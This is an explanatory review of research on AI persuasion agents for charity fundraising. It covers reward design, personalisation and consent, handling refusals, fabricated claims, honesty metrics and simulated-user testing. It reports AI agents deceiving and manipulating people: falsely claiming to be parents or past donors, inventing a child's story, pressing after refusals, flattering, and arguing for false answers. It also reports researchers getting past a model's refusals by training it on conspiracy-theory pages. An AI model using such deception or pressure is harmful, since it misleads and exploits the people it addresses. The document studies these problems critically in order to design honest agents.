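| Reward used in training | Full agreement | Conditional agreement | No decision | Refusal |
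|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 5.0% | 25.0% | 65.8% | 4.2% |
| Final decision | 24.2% | 18.3% | 49.2% | 8.3% |
| Final decision and judge's score | 35.8% | 20.8% | 39.2% | 4.2% |
| Belief changes | 19.2% | 37.5% | 35.8% | 7.5% |
| All three | 52.5% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 9.2% |

The belief reward helped partly because the training method compares four attempts at the same scenario. If all four end the same way, they get the same final reward, but their belief changes usually still differ.

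A model trained on the belief reward alone learned to make persuadees receptive without getting them to commit. Doubling this reward's weight in the combined reward also lowered full agreement, from 52.5% to 30.0% at best. An analysis of individual sentences suggests that this happened because practical details, such as who would do what and when, had the strongest link with full agreement but tended to lower the belief reward. Open questions about the persuadee's concerns raised the belief reward but had no clear link with agreement.

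The trained model asked such questions in about 80% of its opening turns and then moved on to plans and requests. Liu and colleagues present this as learned without instruction, but the prompt included an instruction for every persuader to ask about concerns before arguing. Training may only have taught the small model to follow that instruction.

The persuader won full agreement 75% and 45% of the time against two persuadee models that were not used in its training, more than any other persuader in the comparison. But no people took part, and the belief score is only a language model's estimate of what an imaginary person believes. A designer would have to check that real persuadees' answers change in the same way before relying on the score.

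### What a reward for donations alone can teach

Suppose that 50% of persuadees donate after an honest appeal and 60% donate after a false promise to match their gift. If each donation earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.5 for the honest appeal and 0.6 for the false promise. A selector that learns correctly from this reward will choose the false promise. This requires no intention to deceive, because the reward doesn't depend on why people gave.

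Training can also reward pressure. If a refusal scores 0, an agent loses nothing by asking again after a "no", and some people will give in. In published examples, one of the agents that Hong and colleagues trained on successful human conversations answers a polite refusal by asking for $1 and adding, "Surely that isn't too much to ask?" Their main agent keeps trying after two refusals. The researchers treat this persistence as a strength and criticise other agents for conceding too easily, but a charity might well prefer the agents that conceded.

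The same agent tells a parent, "I have children of my own". It may not have learned to say this from the reward, since human persuaders and language models both produce such sentences. But a reward based only on donations does not discourage them. The large political trials by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because choosing replies for their predicted persuasiveness tended to make the agent's claims less accurate.

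Researchers have added to the basic reward, mostly to make agents more effective or pleasant. PPDPP's penalty of 0.1 per turn discourages rambling, but it also lowers the reward when a persuadee's careful questions lengthen the dialogue. DialogXpert's critic accounts for emotional fit, and Hong and colleagues describe an earlier donation agent whose reward included empathy and politeness. The judge in PROBE-RPO scores whether the persuader asks about concerns and responds to them. These additions may all reduce crude pressure, but an agent can still lie while being polite and empathetic.

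Liu and colleagues also describe a fourth question, which they did not use, about whether the persuadee feels pressured. The program would reverse the sign of that score, so that a rise in pressure reduced the reward. This would be a sensible addition for a prosocial agent, but it could catch only pressure that the persuadee notices, and someone who believes a false promise may feel none.

A designer can penalise false claims directly by having a separate program check each reply. In the example above, a penalty of more than 0.1 would make the false promise worth less than the honest appeal if the checker caught every case. If it caught only 40%, the penalty would have to exceed 0.25, because 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.25 is 0.5. The agent might also learn to word its false claims so that the checker missed them, and then even a large penalty would be ineffective.

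Firm limits are safer when set outside the reward. If the agent chooses from a written list of strategies, the designer can remove self-modelling and personal stories before training, so the agent cannot learn to choose them. Liu and colleagues suggest screening every reply with a separate model that enforces a written policy against manipulation. The program can also end the conversation after a clear refusal, so the agent cannot keep pressing. But the agent may then learn to press harder before the refusal, so the designer still has to read its conversations and ask persuadees whether they felt free to say no.

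## Adapting the choice to the person

A selector trained on thousands of conversations can still treat everyone alike. An agent can adapt to a person's fixed traits, such as age, personality or values, or to what the person says during the conversation, such as a doubt, a refusal or a question about the charity. To adapt to traits, the agent must collect or guess personal data, whereas the replies are already in the conversation.

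### Which appeals suit which personalities

Every participant in PersuasionForGood had filled in a survey, so Wang and colleagues could test whether the link between a strategy and donating depended on the persuadee's traits. In the 252 conversations they analysed, emotion appeals had almost no link with donating on average, but the link was positive for more extroverted people. The interaction coefficient was 0.54, so a one-unit rise in the extroversion score multiplied the odds ratio for an emotion appeal by about 1.7 (*e*^0.54). More neurotic people were more likely to donate if the persuader asked about their own experience, and more intuitive decision makers were more likely to donate after foot-in-the-door.

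These results are weak evidence, partly because there were so many tests. The researchers tested ten strategies against five personality traits, six moral concerns and two decision styles, for a total of 130 interactions. If none were real, six or seven would still look significant by chance. At least seven of the 70 tests involving personality or decision style were significant, compared with the three or four expected by chance. Some of these may be real, but it isn't possible to tell which from the data. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0004, and the p-value for extroversion was above 0.01.

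The sample is also too small to reliably detect anything but a very large difference in how an appeal affects different kinds of people. Suppose that half of the 252 persuadees were extroverts, and that half of the extroverts and half of the others heard an emotion appeal, making four groups of 63. The margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way for the appeal's effect on everyone, but about 25 points for the difference between its effects on extroverts and on others.

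Wang and colleagues warn against reading too much into the interactions. They also cite an earlier study of single messages, in which emotional arguments worked better on conscientious, open and agreeable people. None of those three traits interacted significantly with emotion appeals in Wang and colleagues' own data.

### Estimating personality during the conversation

A charity can't ask every visitor to complete a 62-question survey. In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (January 2026), Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda trained an agent to estimate a person's answers from the chat.

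The method starts with 32 traits from the PersuasionForGood survey. Twenty-five are numerical, such as personality scores, and seven are categorical. The program turns each categorical trait into eight numbers, which gives 25 + 7 × 8, or 81 numbers per person. A small network learns to predict all 81 from the latest exchange. During a conversation, the program updates this estimate every turn and appends it to the 384 numbers that represent the dialogue so far. A selector trained by Q-learning uses the combined list to choose among 27 strategies.

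The reward is 0.4 times an agreement score, plus 0.4 times a donation score, minus 0.2 times a score for changing one's mind. The last term makes sense because many persuadees in PersuasionForGood promised money and gave none.

In simulated conversations, agents with the personality estimate generally collected more reward than agents without it, and the penalty reduced changes of mind. But other small networks predicted these rewards, and on real conversations their predictions explained only about 16% of the variation in donations, 6% in changes of mind and 1% in agreement. An agent could therefore collect high predicted rewards without persuading anyone, and Zeng and colleagues did not test their agents on people.

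It is also unclear what the estimate adds. The program computes it from an exchange the selector already sees, so it contains no new facts about the persuadee. At best, it makes patterns in the text easier for the selector to use. The persuadee was a language model, and the researchers did not assume it had a stable personality.

### Practising with many kinds of persuadee

A selector trained with one simulated persuadee may work poorly with most others. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Strength Lies in Differences!* with 300 simulated persuadees, each given a personality trait, a decision-making style and instructions for resisting persuasion. PPDPP, the small planner trained with a single kind of user, persuaded 47% of those described as open to experience but only 12% of those described as neurotic.

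The paper's own method, TRIP, makes two changes. Before each choice, a language model writes down what the persuadee seems to want and will probably say next, and the planner takes these guesses as input along with the conversation. The planner's training also uses 40 different simulated persuadees instead of one. The table shows how often each version obtained a promise to donate within ten turns.

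| Agent | Success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 9.3% |
| PPDPP | 32.3% |
| TRIP with one practice persuadee | 44.0% |
| TRIP without the guesses | 51.3% |
| TRIP | 55.3% |

Varied practice made a larger difference than the guesses, which added four percentage points, or 12 persuadees out of 300. That gain could easily be chance. TRIP also had an advantage in this test because the researchers built its practice persuadees the same way as the test ones. In a small trial with 20 crowdworkers, TRIP again did better than PPDPP.

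TRIP varied its approach by personality. Its sequences of strategies were more alike for persuadees with the same personality than for those with different ones, while the reverse was true of PPDPP. But this variation doesn't show that TRIP chose well. When a neurotic persuadee said they had their own children to support, TRIP replied, "As a parent myself", and claimed to have given $100. Both claims are false, and the first is more manipulative because the agent tailored it to what the persuadee had just said.

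Zhang, Huang and colleagues defend choosing a personal story by citing Wang and colleagues for the idea that other people's experiences influence neurotic people. The results in PersuasionForGood don't support this. Among neurotic persuadees, donating was associated with being asked about their own experience, and the estimate for personal stories was negative, though not significant.

### Answering doubts and refusals

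Tian, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding User Resistance Strategies in Persuasive Conversations*, labelled 447 remarks in which PersuasionForGood persuadees resisted, drawn from 166 conversations. Of these persuadees, 22% donated, compared with 60% of the others. The last column below lists possible responses for an agent that respects refusals.

| Type of resistance | Example | Remarks | Suitable response |
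|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | "Let's leave it at that." | 127 | Offer to end the conversation |
| Weighting attributes (dwelling on facts that fit one's existing view) | The money may buy an executive a yacht | 116 | Answer that worry with evidence |
| Self-assertion | "This is all I can afford" | 114 | Accept the answer and don't ask for more |
| Contesting the content | "That doesn't sound very good." | 84 | Ask what sounds wrong, then correct or concede it |
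| Attitude bolstering | "don't light yourself on fire to keep others warm" | 5 | Accept the person's priorities |
| Contesting the strategy | "Pushiness does not make for a good salesperson." | 1 | Apologise and stop pressing |

Persuadees who asserted themselves donated least often (13 of 82), and those who focused on particular worries donated most often (21 of 79). Tian and colleagues conclude that self-assertion is hard for a persuader to handle and that evidence can sometimes settle a worry. The point about worries is useful to a designer, although the difference in donation rates is small enough to be chance. But in calling self-assertion hard to handle, they treat a clear answer as an obstacle. One remark in this category, "0.60 still sounds good to me", came from a persuadee who was willing to donate and resisted only the persuader's request for a larger donation.

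Researchers also disagree about whether a question is resistance. Dutt, Sinha and colleagues (2021), in *RESPER*, used a similar list for 530 of the same conversations but included requests for information, which were the most common type. Each request was associated with about 20% higher odds of refusing to donate. A planner that learned from this association might discourage people from asking questions, which would be a serious fault in a prosocial agent. Sceptical people ask more questions, and good answers may persuade some of them.

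When a persuadee doubts how a charity spends its money, much depends on the content of the answer. In one PersuasionForGood conversation, a persuadee asks how anyone can know that donations aren't "simply buying another yacht for an executive". The persuader replies that tax paperwork and financial statements can help to "weed out good from bad". Tian and colleagues count this as a credibility appeal that addresses the concern. The advice is reasonable, but it leaves the persuadee to do the checking and gives no information about Save the Children.

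The automated planners did no better when a simulated persuadee asked what percentage of the money reaches children. PPDPP assured the persuadee that the contribution would make a real impact, and TRIP expressed understanding and called the charity highly reputable, but neither gave a percentage.

A better policy would treat the yacht remark as a doubt about spending, choose a credibility appeal and look up the accounts before replying. Suppose an imaginary charity's accounts show that it spends 85 cents of each dollar on its programmes and pays its chief executive $300,000. The agent could say that the question is fair, give both figures, say where to find the accounts and ask whether that answers the concern.

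The next step depends on the reply. If the persuadee says this is better than they expected, the agent can explain how to donate. If they ask what happens to the other 15 cents, the agent still needs to answer a factual question. If they say $300,000 is too much, they have understood the facts but disagree about what is acceptable, so the agent should acknowledge the disagreement and stop discussing it.

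To follow such a policy, the agent has to recognise the kind of resistance it meets. Tian and colleagues' classifier was right 67% of the time, even though it only had to sort remarks that people had already marked as resistant. It misclassified 28% of the specific worries as avoidance, which would lead an agent to end the conversation instead of answering. It also missed a quarter of the avoidant remarks, which would lead an agent to keep arguing with someone who wants to leave. The classifier in RESPER had to find the resistance as well as sort it, and most of its errors were failures to detect it. Current language models probably do better, but a designer should check this on real conversations. If the agent is unsure, it can ask whether the person wants to continue.

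### How much personal data adds

In an experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the odds of persuasion were 81.2% higher for GPT-4 with demographic facts about its opponent than for human debaters without them. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites this result in describing a consensus that personalisation is decisive. But the figure combines the effect of personal data with the difference between GPT-4 and a person, so attributing it to personalisation alone can overstate the case.

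*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) describes other experiments in which AI-written messages did work better when they matched the reader's personality, although the effects were small in one study of political advertisements. These experiments used single messages, but an agent in a conversation has other ways to learn what matters to someone.

The large political trials by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested personalisation in conversation. In one version, the prompt included the participant's initial opinion and written reasons for it. In the others, the researchers used this information and nine demographic and political facts either to fine-tune the model or to train the reward model that picked its replies. Overall, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points out of 100 (plausible range 0.22 to 0.64), about a fifth of the gain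 from instructing the model to use facts. No method added more than one point in any experiment.

Adapting to people may still be useful. Even the models without personal data could read and answer every reply over several turns, so the trial shows only that personal data added very little to this.

Results for political opinions may not apply to donations. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested donations in two experiments with a total of 1,300 Americans. Each participant saw six short social media posts for cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. People wrote half of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, some suited the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and others suited someone with the opposite profile. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning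 man might see a post written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

In the first experiment, personalised posts raised no more than generic ones. In the second, a personalised post raised an average of 13.7% of the ten-cent bonus, compared with 11.1% for a generic post. The difference is almost a quarter in relative terms, but only about a quarter of a cent. Donations to all six posts came from the same bonus, so a personalised post may have taken money from the others without increasing the total.

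Caffier and colleagues suggest that personalisation worked in the second experiment because the human writers were addressing people like themselves. This explanation is doubtful because GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both experiments and the benefit did not differ significantly between human and AI posts.

In the second experiment, participants rated GPT-4.5's personalised posts about as persuasive as its generic ones (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7), but they rated its mismatched posts lower, at 4.55. An agent that infers traits from a few lines of chat will sometimes get them wrong, although few of its errors would be as complete as the reversed profiles in this experiment.

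Changing the agent's manner may not raise more money either. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments that varied a charity chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality. The changes affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

### Personal data and consent

These studies use sensitive data. Caffier and colleagues needed only four facts about each person, but two were politics and religiosity. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* adds ethnicity, education, employment and a personal value in the participant's own words. Visitors to a charity's website, unlike participants in an experiment, have not agreed to supply such facts.

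Wang and colleagues want designers to tell persuadees clearly why they are collecting personal information and analysing psychological traits, and to get their active consent. The law often requires this too. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, and an organisation will usually need explicit consent to use such data to choose its appeals.

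Inferring traits from dialogue does not remove the risk of manipulation, although Zeng and colleagues present it as a way to avoid manipulation because the agent does not rely on fixed stereotypes. Unlike people who fill in a survey, people whose personality a program infers from their wording don't know what they have revealed, so they can't correct its mistakes.

Before using a person's traits, an agent could ask, "May I use your age and what you've told us about your faith to decide which information to show you?" It should explain that the aim is to encourage a donation, and work just as well for anyone who says no. Personalisation has added little in trials, so most charities could collect no traits at all.

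Adapting to replies raises fewer difficulties, because the person chooses what to say and can see how the agent responds. But someone who explains a refusal may mention a lost job or an illness. The agent needs to know this so that it can stop asking for money, but the charity has no good reason to copy it into a donor record and should delete it unless the person agrees otherwise.

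## Keeping the agent's claims true

When a persuadee has doubts about executive pay, figures from the agent help only if they are right. Language models sometimes state invented details as fact, an error called hallucination, and the choice of strategy can make this more likely. A label such as "credibility appeal" or "personal story" specifies what kind of sentence to write but supplies no facts. If a planner chooses a story about a child the charity has helped, and the prompt contains no such story, the model can still write a fluent one, inventing the child's name and a happy ending.

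*Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval* (Furumai, Legaspi and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot collecting for Save the Children that invented a girl named Maria, who had dropped out of school to help her family and went back thanks to the charity. Removing Maria would make the reply true but leave it without a story. The researchers therefore built PersuaBot, which keeps the strategy but searches for real facts to carry it out.

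### How PersuaBot replaces invented facts

PersuaBot writes each reply in five steps:

1. A language model drafts a reply without a list of strategies to choose from.
2. The model splits the draft into sections and labels the purpose of each, such as "tell an impact story".
3. The program breaks each section into separate claims, searches a collection of documents for evidence on each one, and has the model judge whether the evidence supports it. Sections that make no factual claim skip this step.
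4. If a section fails the check, the model writes a search query based on the section's purpose. For Maria, the query is "An inspiring story about how Save the Children saved a child". A search for Maria by name might have found nothing useful. If the new search also finds nothing, the program drops the strategy.
5. The model rewrites the whole reply using the facts it has found, including answers to any question the persuadee asked.

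In the published example, the search finds the story of two sisters, Maha, 10, and Maya, 16. A landmine in Yemen injured them while they were collecting firewood. The final reply tells this story, and the closing appeal mentions the sisters instead of Maria.

Furumai and colleagues tested PersuaBot with GPT-3.5, a long-outdated OpenAI model. They recruited 160 crowdworkers, 40 for each of four chatbots, and checked 465 claims from the conversations. The last column shows how well each chatbot avoided pretending to be human.

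| Chatbot | Claims supported | Persuasive (1 to 5) | Honest about itself (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersuaBot | 94.3% | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Fact-focused chatbot | 88.8% | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| RAP, with its fixed order of appeals | 79.9% | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 76.1% | 3.5 | 3.8 |

PersuaBot clearly made fewer unsupported claims than GPT-3.5 alone. Its 0.4-point lead in persuasiveness is less certain. Based on the published spread of the ratings, a gap that large between groups of this size would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

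The fact-focused chatbot removed unsupported claims without looking for replacements that served the same purpose. This sometimes left it with too little to say, so it made up new claims while trying to be persuasive.

Agents made unsupported claims more often when users were sceptical. In simulated conversations about donating, 79.2% of GPT-3.5's claims had support when the user was easy to persuade, compared with 64.4% when the user was unfriendly or sceptical. PersuaBot's rate fell from 100% to 91.0%. Furumai and colleagues suggest that chatbots try to offer difficult users facts that match their preferences, which would make them most likely to invent evidence for the users who most want it.

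In the donation task, "supported" meant only that a claim agreed with documents from Save the Children's own website. A website written to attract donors is unlikely to include much criticism, so a designer should add audited accounts and independent assessments to the collection.

Before any conversation starts, staff can collect true material for each permitted strategy and record its source. Examples include spending figures for credibility appeals and stories that real people have agreed to share. The selector can then exclude any strategy that lacks suitable material, such as storytelling when there is no true story to tell.

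### Checking hundreds of thousands of claims

Large trials produce too many claims for people to check, so Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues automated the work for their 2025 political experiments. GPT-4o read every message and listed the claims that could be tested against evidence, which came to 466,769 claims from about 91,000 conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate) and gave a short justification with links to its sources. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50.

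To validate the method, two professional fact-checkers assessed 198 of the messages. The program's answers correlated with the average of the fact-checkers' answers at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for the claims' accuracy.

These results are good but have limits. A correlation measures how similarly the program and the people rank messages, but it would be just as high if the program scored every message ten points too high. The researchers also chose messages spread evenly from very inaccurate to very accurate, which tends to give a higher correlation than a random sample would. All 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so the check may work less well on other models. The method is therefore better for comparing two versions of an agent than for establishing exactly how often either is wrong.

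### More persuasive, less accurate

On average, 81% of the claims in these experiments counted as accurate. The rate was lower in some of the most persuasive conditions. The information prompt, which was the most persuasive, also made leading models less accurate:

| Model | Accurate claims with the information prompt | With other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
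| GPT-4.5, second study | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third study | 72% | 82% |

One plausible explanation is that a model told to supply many facts runs out of facts it knows well. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than ten with the other prompts.

Newer models were not always more accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. In the second study, the share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points higher for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-3.5, which was released more than two years earlier. A designer who switches to a newer model should therefore measure accuracy again.

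The effect of extra training depended on the method. Choosing each reply with a reward model made the open-weight Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive but lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning the same models on successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points without a detectable gain in persuasion.

Fine-tuning did increase persuasion in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (October 2026). The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that other developers had altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to make texts more persuasive, so they first trained it on web pages promoting conspiracy theories, which overcame the refusals. They then fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments. Finally, they used preference optimisation, training it on pairs of arguments for the same claim to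 favour the one that had persuaded people more.

The researchers randomly assigned 835 Americans to read texts on ten political questions from one of the three versions, from GPT-4 or from a neutral source. Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments raised the average change in attitude from 0.10 to 0.18 on the study's scale, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimisation added only 0.03 standard deviations, and GPT-4's texts changed attitudes no more than the neutral ones did.

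The two studies' results for fine-tuning need not conflict, because they used different training data and different starting models, and the 2026 study tested written texts instead of conversations. The 2026 study was not preregistered, and its last two training stages drew on the same collection of arguments, which may explain why the last stage added so little. It also did not measure whether the texts were true, which is a serious gap for a prosocial agent, especially when the training began with conspiracy theories.

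Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also looked at the 500 conversations they predicted would be most persuasive, given the model, prompt and training. In these, the AI made an average of 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. Multiplying these figures gives roughly six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation in the most persuasive group and about one overall.

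### Do false claims persuade, or just accompany persuasion?

The evidence suggests that an agent can avoid falsehoods with little loss of persuasiveness. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, it was not significantly more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt. The test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. However, in a separate analysis of all the conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict more persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

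The comparison of AI systems with expert humans by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (June 2026) points to the same conclusion. It included 13 groups of persuaders on political topics, among them ordinary people, championship debaters and several AI models. The average number of claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between the groups (R² = 0.89), while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. If only true claims persuaded people, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor.

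Thirteen groups are too few to draw much from the exact gap between 0.89 and 0.75. The researchers did not randomise the number of claims. The closest they came was to limit some AI persuaders to the length and speed of human messages. This cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12 and reduced its effect on opinions by 4.2 points. But the limit also made the messages shorter and slower, so having fewer claims may not explain the whole drop. After coaching, debaters made 54% more claims but were not significantly more persuasive.

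Together, the two studies suggest that persuasion depends on the amount of apparently relevant information, and that its accuracy makes little difference. Designers who want an honest agent should therefore be able to replace a false claim with a true one without making the agent much less persuasive. Removing the claim without replacing it may reduce persuasion more, although the shorter replies in the conspiracy experiments worked at least as well as the long ones.

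A charity also can't infer from its fundraising results that the agent's claims are accurate. In the fundraising part of the 2026 study, the AI raised far more than professional canvassers. Its prompt called for concrete facts about what individual donations achieve, which persuade donors but are easy to invent.

### Why persuadees can't do the checking

User complaints and ratings would not reveal that an agent makes things up. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked persuadees whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between their answers and the share of inaccurate claims was 0.05, so inaccuracy accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in their answers. The feeling of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

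People do little better when they have money at stake and know that their partner may be misleading them. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran a ten-question quiz with bonuses for the most accurate players. Some players worked alone, while others chatted about each question with a person or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and knew that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful". For each question, the program randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human partners could also win bonuses.

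Some wrong answers were made up. One question asked which civilisation had no written language, the Incan or the "Shiamesh", which never existed. The correct answer was the Incan.

| Persuader | Players followed truthful persuasion | Players followed deceptive persuasion | Accuracy after truthful persuasion | Accuracy after deceptive persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
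| People | 85.1% | 35.4% | 78.0% | 62.4% |

The first two columns greatly overstate how persuasive the truth was, because many players would have chosen the right answer anyway. Players working alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points from that baseline when it argued for the truth and lowered accuracy by 15.1 points when it argued against the truth. These two effects did not differ significantly in size. About 91% of the players who talked with Claude correctly guessed that it was an AI, so recognising this did not protect them. Claude's advantage over human persuaders shrank by about one percentage point with each question.

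People can learn to distrust a bad adviser if someone tells them when it was wrong. In Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In one experiment, the adviser was an AI that was either right about all of the first four questions or wrong about all of them. On the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the participant had given with confidence.

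Participants who had learned the correct answer after each conversation gave in to the previously reliable adviser 67% of the time and to the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be chance. Four wrong answers in a row had not reduced the adviser's influence. Donors usually get no feedback either, since nobody tells them later that Maria did not exist.

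Prior knowledge offers some protection against false claims. Across the four experiments, truthful AI arguments had an advantage of about 17 percentage points over false ones among participants who were 90% confident in their original answer, but only about one point among those who were 50% confident. Few donors know how a charity spends its money or how many children it reached last year, so a false figure about either may persuade them as easily as a true one.

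### What changes when a model argues for a falsehood

Jones and colleagues also had a language model label the strategies in all 3,563 of their conversations. When an AI persuader argued for a wrong answer, it made at least one false statement in 94% of conversations, compared with 7% when it argued for a right one. The corresponding figures for statements that were misleading but not strictly false were 68% and 5%.

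AI persuaders also argued differently when defending a wrong answer. They had 62% lower odds of using mathematics and 36% lower odds of appealing to a general principle, such as a scientific law. They had 68% higher odds of acknowledging the other person's view with phrases like "I get why you'd think that, but...". A designer can't use this pattern to detect lies, because truthful persuaders also acknowledge people's views. But it suggests that a reply that expresses a lot of understanding but gives no reasoning or evidence deserves a closer look.

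Misleading statements and flattery were both associated with success. When the AI flattered the participant in its first message, its odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times as high, even after the researchers accounted for features of the participant's opening message, such as whether it expressed disagreement. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the success, but a planner that learns from successful conversations would still learn to flatter.

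A model may also stop defending a false answer. GPT-4.5 sometimes conceded that the participant was right. GPT-5, which replaced it in the last experiment, never did so in 702 conversations. The researchers had removed the questions that caused the most concessions, but on the remaining questions GPT-4.5 had still conceded 4.6% of the time when defending wrong answers. Designers should not count on a newer model to correct itself when it is instructed to defend a false answer.

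An agent that argues for the truth can still get details wrong. In the last experiment, the AI made a false statement in 4.8% of the conversations where it had the right answer. Several of these statements came from a question that compared a billiard ball with an Earth scaled down to match it and asked which had the smoother surface. The AI correctly argued that the Earth did, but gave the height of the shrunken Mount Everest as about 0.15 millimetres, when the true figure is around 0.04. Similarly, an agent can be right that a charity does good work but misstate how many children it helped.

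### Reporting honesty beside effectiveness

The people an agent is persuading can't be relied on to notice its false claims, so testers have to look for them. The following procedure checks for the main kinds of dishonesty in the same conversations used to measure persuasion.

1. **Count false claims.** Use a program to extract every checkable claim and test it against sources that include independent ones. Have people check a random sample, including claims that the program accepted. Report the number of false claims per conversation as well as the percentage. An agent that makes ten claims with 10% false tells each person one falsehood on average, while one that makes 30 claims with 5% false tells them 1.5. List claims without enough evidence separately, since some of them may be true.

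2. **Count false claims about the speaker.** A search of the charity's documents will neither confirm nor refute "As a parent myself", so this count needs its own rule. Flag every statement that claims or implies a human life, such as having a family or remembering a past donation. A yes-or-no count is clearer than a general honesty rating. Some of PersuaBot's raters may have marked it down for calling something "a beautiful and meditative art", which sounds like a personal opinion but is hardly a lie.

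3. **Look for omissions.** Before the test, write a list of facts that could reasonably change someone's decision, such as the share of donations spent on programmes or whether a gift will repeat each month. Then record whether the agent mentioned each one when it was relevant and whether it answered when asked. PersuaBot told one simulated user that giving through a retirement account could bring tax benefits, without adding that US law reserves these for older account holders. At least two people should judge omissions independently, because misleading statements are hard to identify. In the study by Jones and colleagues, agreement between two human raters on such statements was only 0.36 (kappa), the lowest of any category.

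4. **Set limits before seeing the results.** Publish the three counts in the same table as the donations or vaccinations, for every version of the agent. Decide in advance how many false claims would rule a version out, and choose the most effective of those that pass. Combining honesty and effectiveness into a single score would let a version make up for extra lies by raising more money.

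## Testing with simulated users and model judges

Researchers can count an agent's false claims from a transcript alone, but to measure its persuasiveness they need someone for it to persuade. In most studies of planners, another language model simulates that person, and often a third model judges the result.

Researchers use simulated users mainly because tests with them are cheaper, faster and easier to repeat than tests with people. To test Tool-Mediated Interaction, Chen and colleagues ran 3,600 donation conversations, which would have taken 600 hours of paid time if a person had spent ten minutes on each. Every version of the agent talked to the same 200 characters, so no version could do better because it was assigned more generous persuadees. Simulated persuadees also have no money to lose, so researchers can use them to test manipulative agents that they could not ethically try on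 people.

### How a simulated test works

The donation test that Yang and colleagues built for METRO is typical. Each of its 200 simulated users has a persona that combines one of five personality traits, one of four decision-making styles and a short description. A persona can also include a starting attitude, as in the tests by Nozue and colleagues. Designers should hide the persona from the persuader, as Chen and colleagues did, because a real agent doesn't know in advance what a stranger is thinking.

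The conversation lasts up to eight turns. A model judge classifies the character's attitude five times, and each answer is scored as −1 for rejecting, −0.5 for neutral, 0.1 for positive or 1 for donating. The conversation succeeds if the average score is above 0.6. For example, three "donating" answers and two "positive" answers average 0.64, which is a success. Changing one "positive" answer to "neutral" would lower the average to 0.52, below the threshold.

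The success rate depends heavily on these choices. In METRO's test, an agent with an ordinary prompt persuaded 90% of the agreeable characters but only 25% of the neurotic ones, so a different mix of characters would have changed the overall rate of 62%. In TRIP's test, where the characters had instructions to resist, the corresponding rate was 9%, though the two tests also differed in other ways. Neither rate reliably predicts how many real people would donate.

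### Simulated persuadees agree too easily

In the November 2026 test of Tool-Mediated Interaction, simulated persuadees donated in 85% to 97% of conversations, depending on the model and method. Wang and colleagues found that 54% of people donated in the original task.

The human persuadees had real earnings at stake and were talking to other crowdworkers, while the simulated ones had an imaginary $2 and were talking to a modern language model. AI systems can now raise more money than professional canvassers, so some of the gap may reflect better persuasion. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from an overly generous simulator.

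Privacy may also matter, because the simulated persuadees decided during the conversation, whereas people in PersuasionForGood decided privately afterwards and often broke their promises. If 95% of a group agreed to donate and 43% of those gave nothing, as in the labelled conversations, 54% of the group would donate. The exact match is a coincidence, but broken promises alone could produce a gap of this size.

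DeepSeek succeeded about 93% of the time with all three methods, so the success rate was too close to its maximum to distinguish them. The average donation was more informative because it had plenty of room to rise.

Yang and colleagues tested eight agents on both simulated characters and people. All eight did worse with people. The table shows four of the agents.

| Agent | Success with simulated persuadees | Success with people |
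|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 62.0% | 33.3% |
| GDP-Zero | 66.0% | 60.0% |
| PPDPP | 73.0% | 63.3% |
| METRO | 78.0% | 66.1% |

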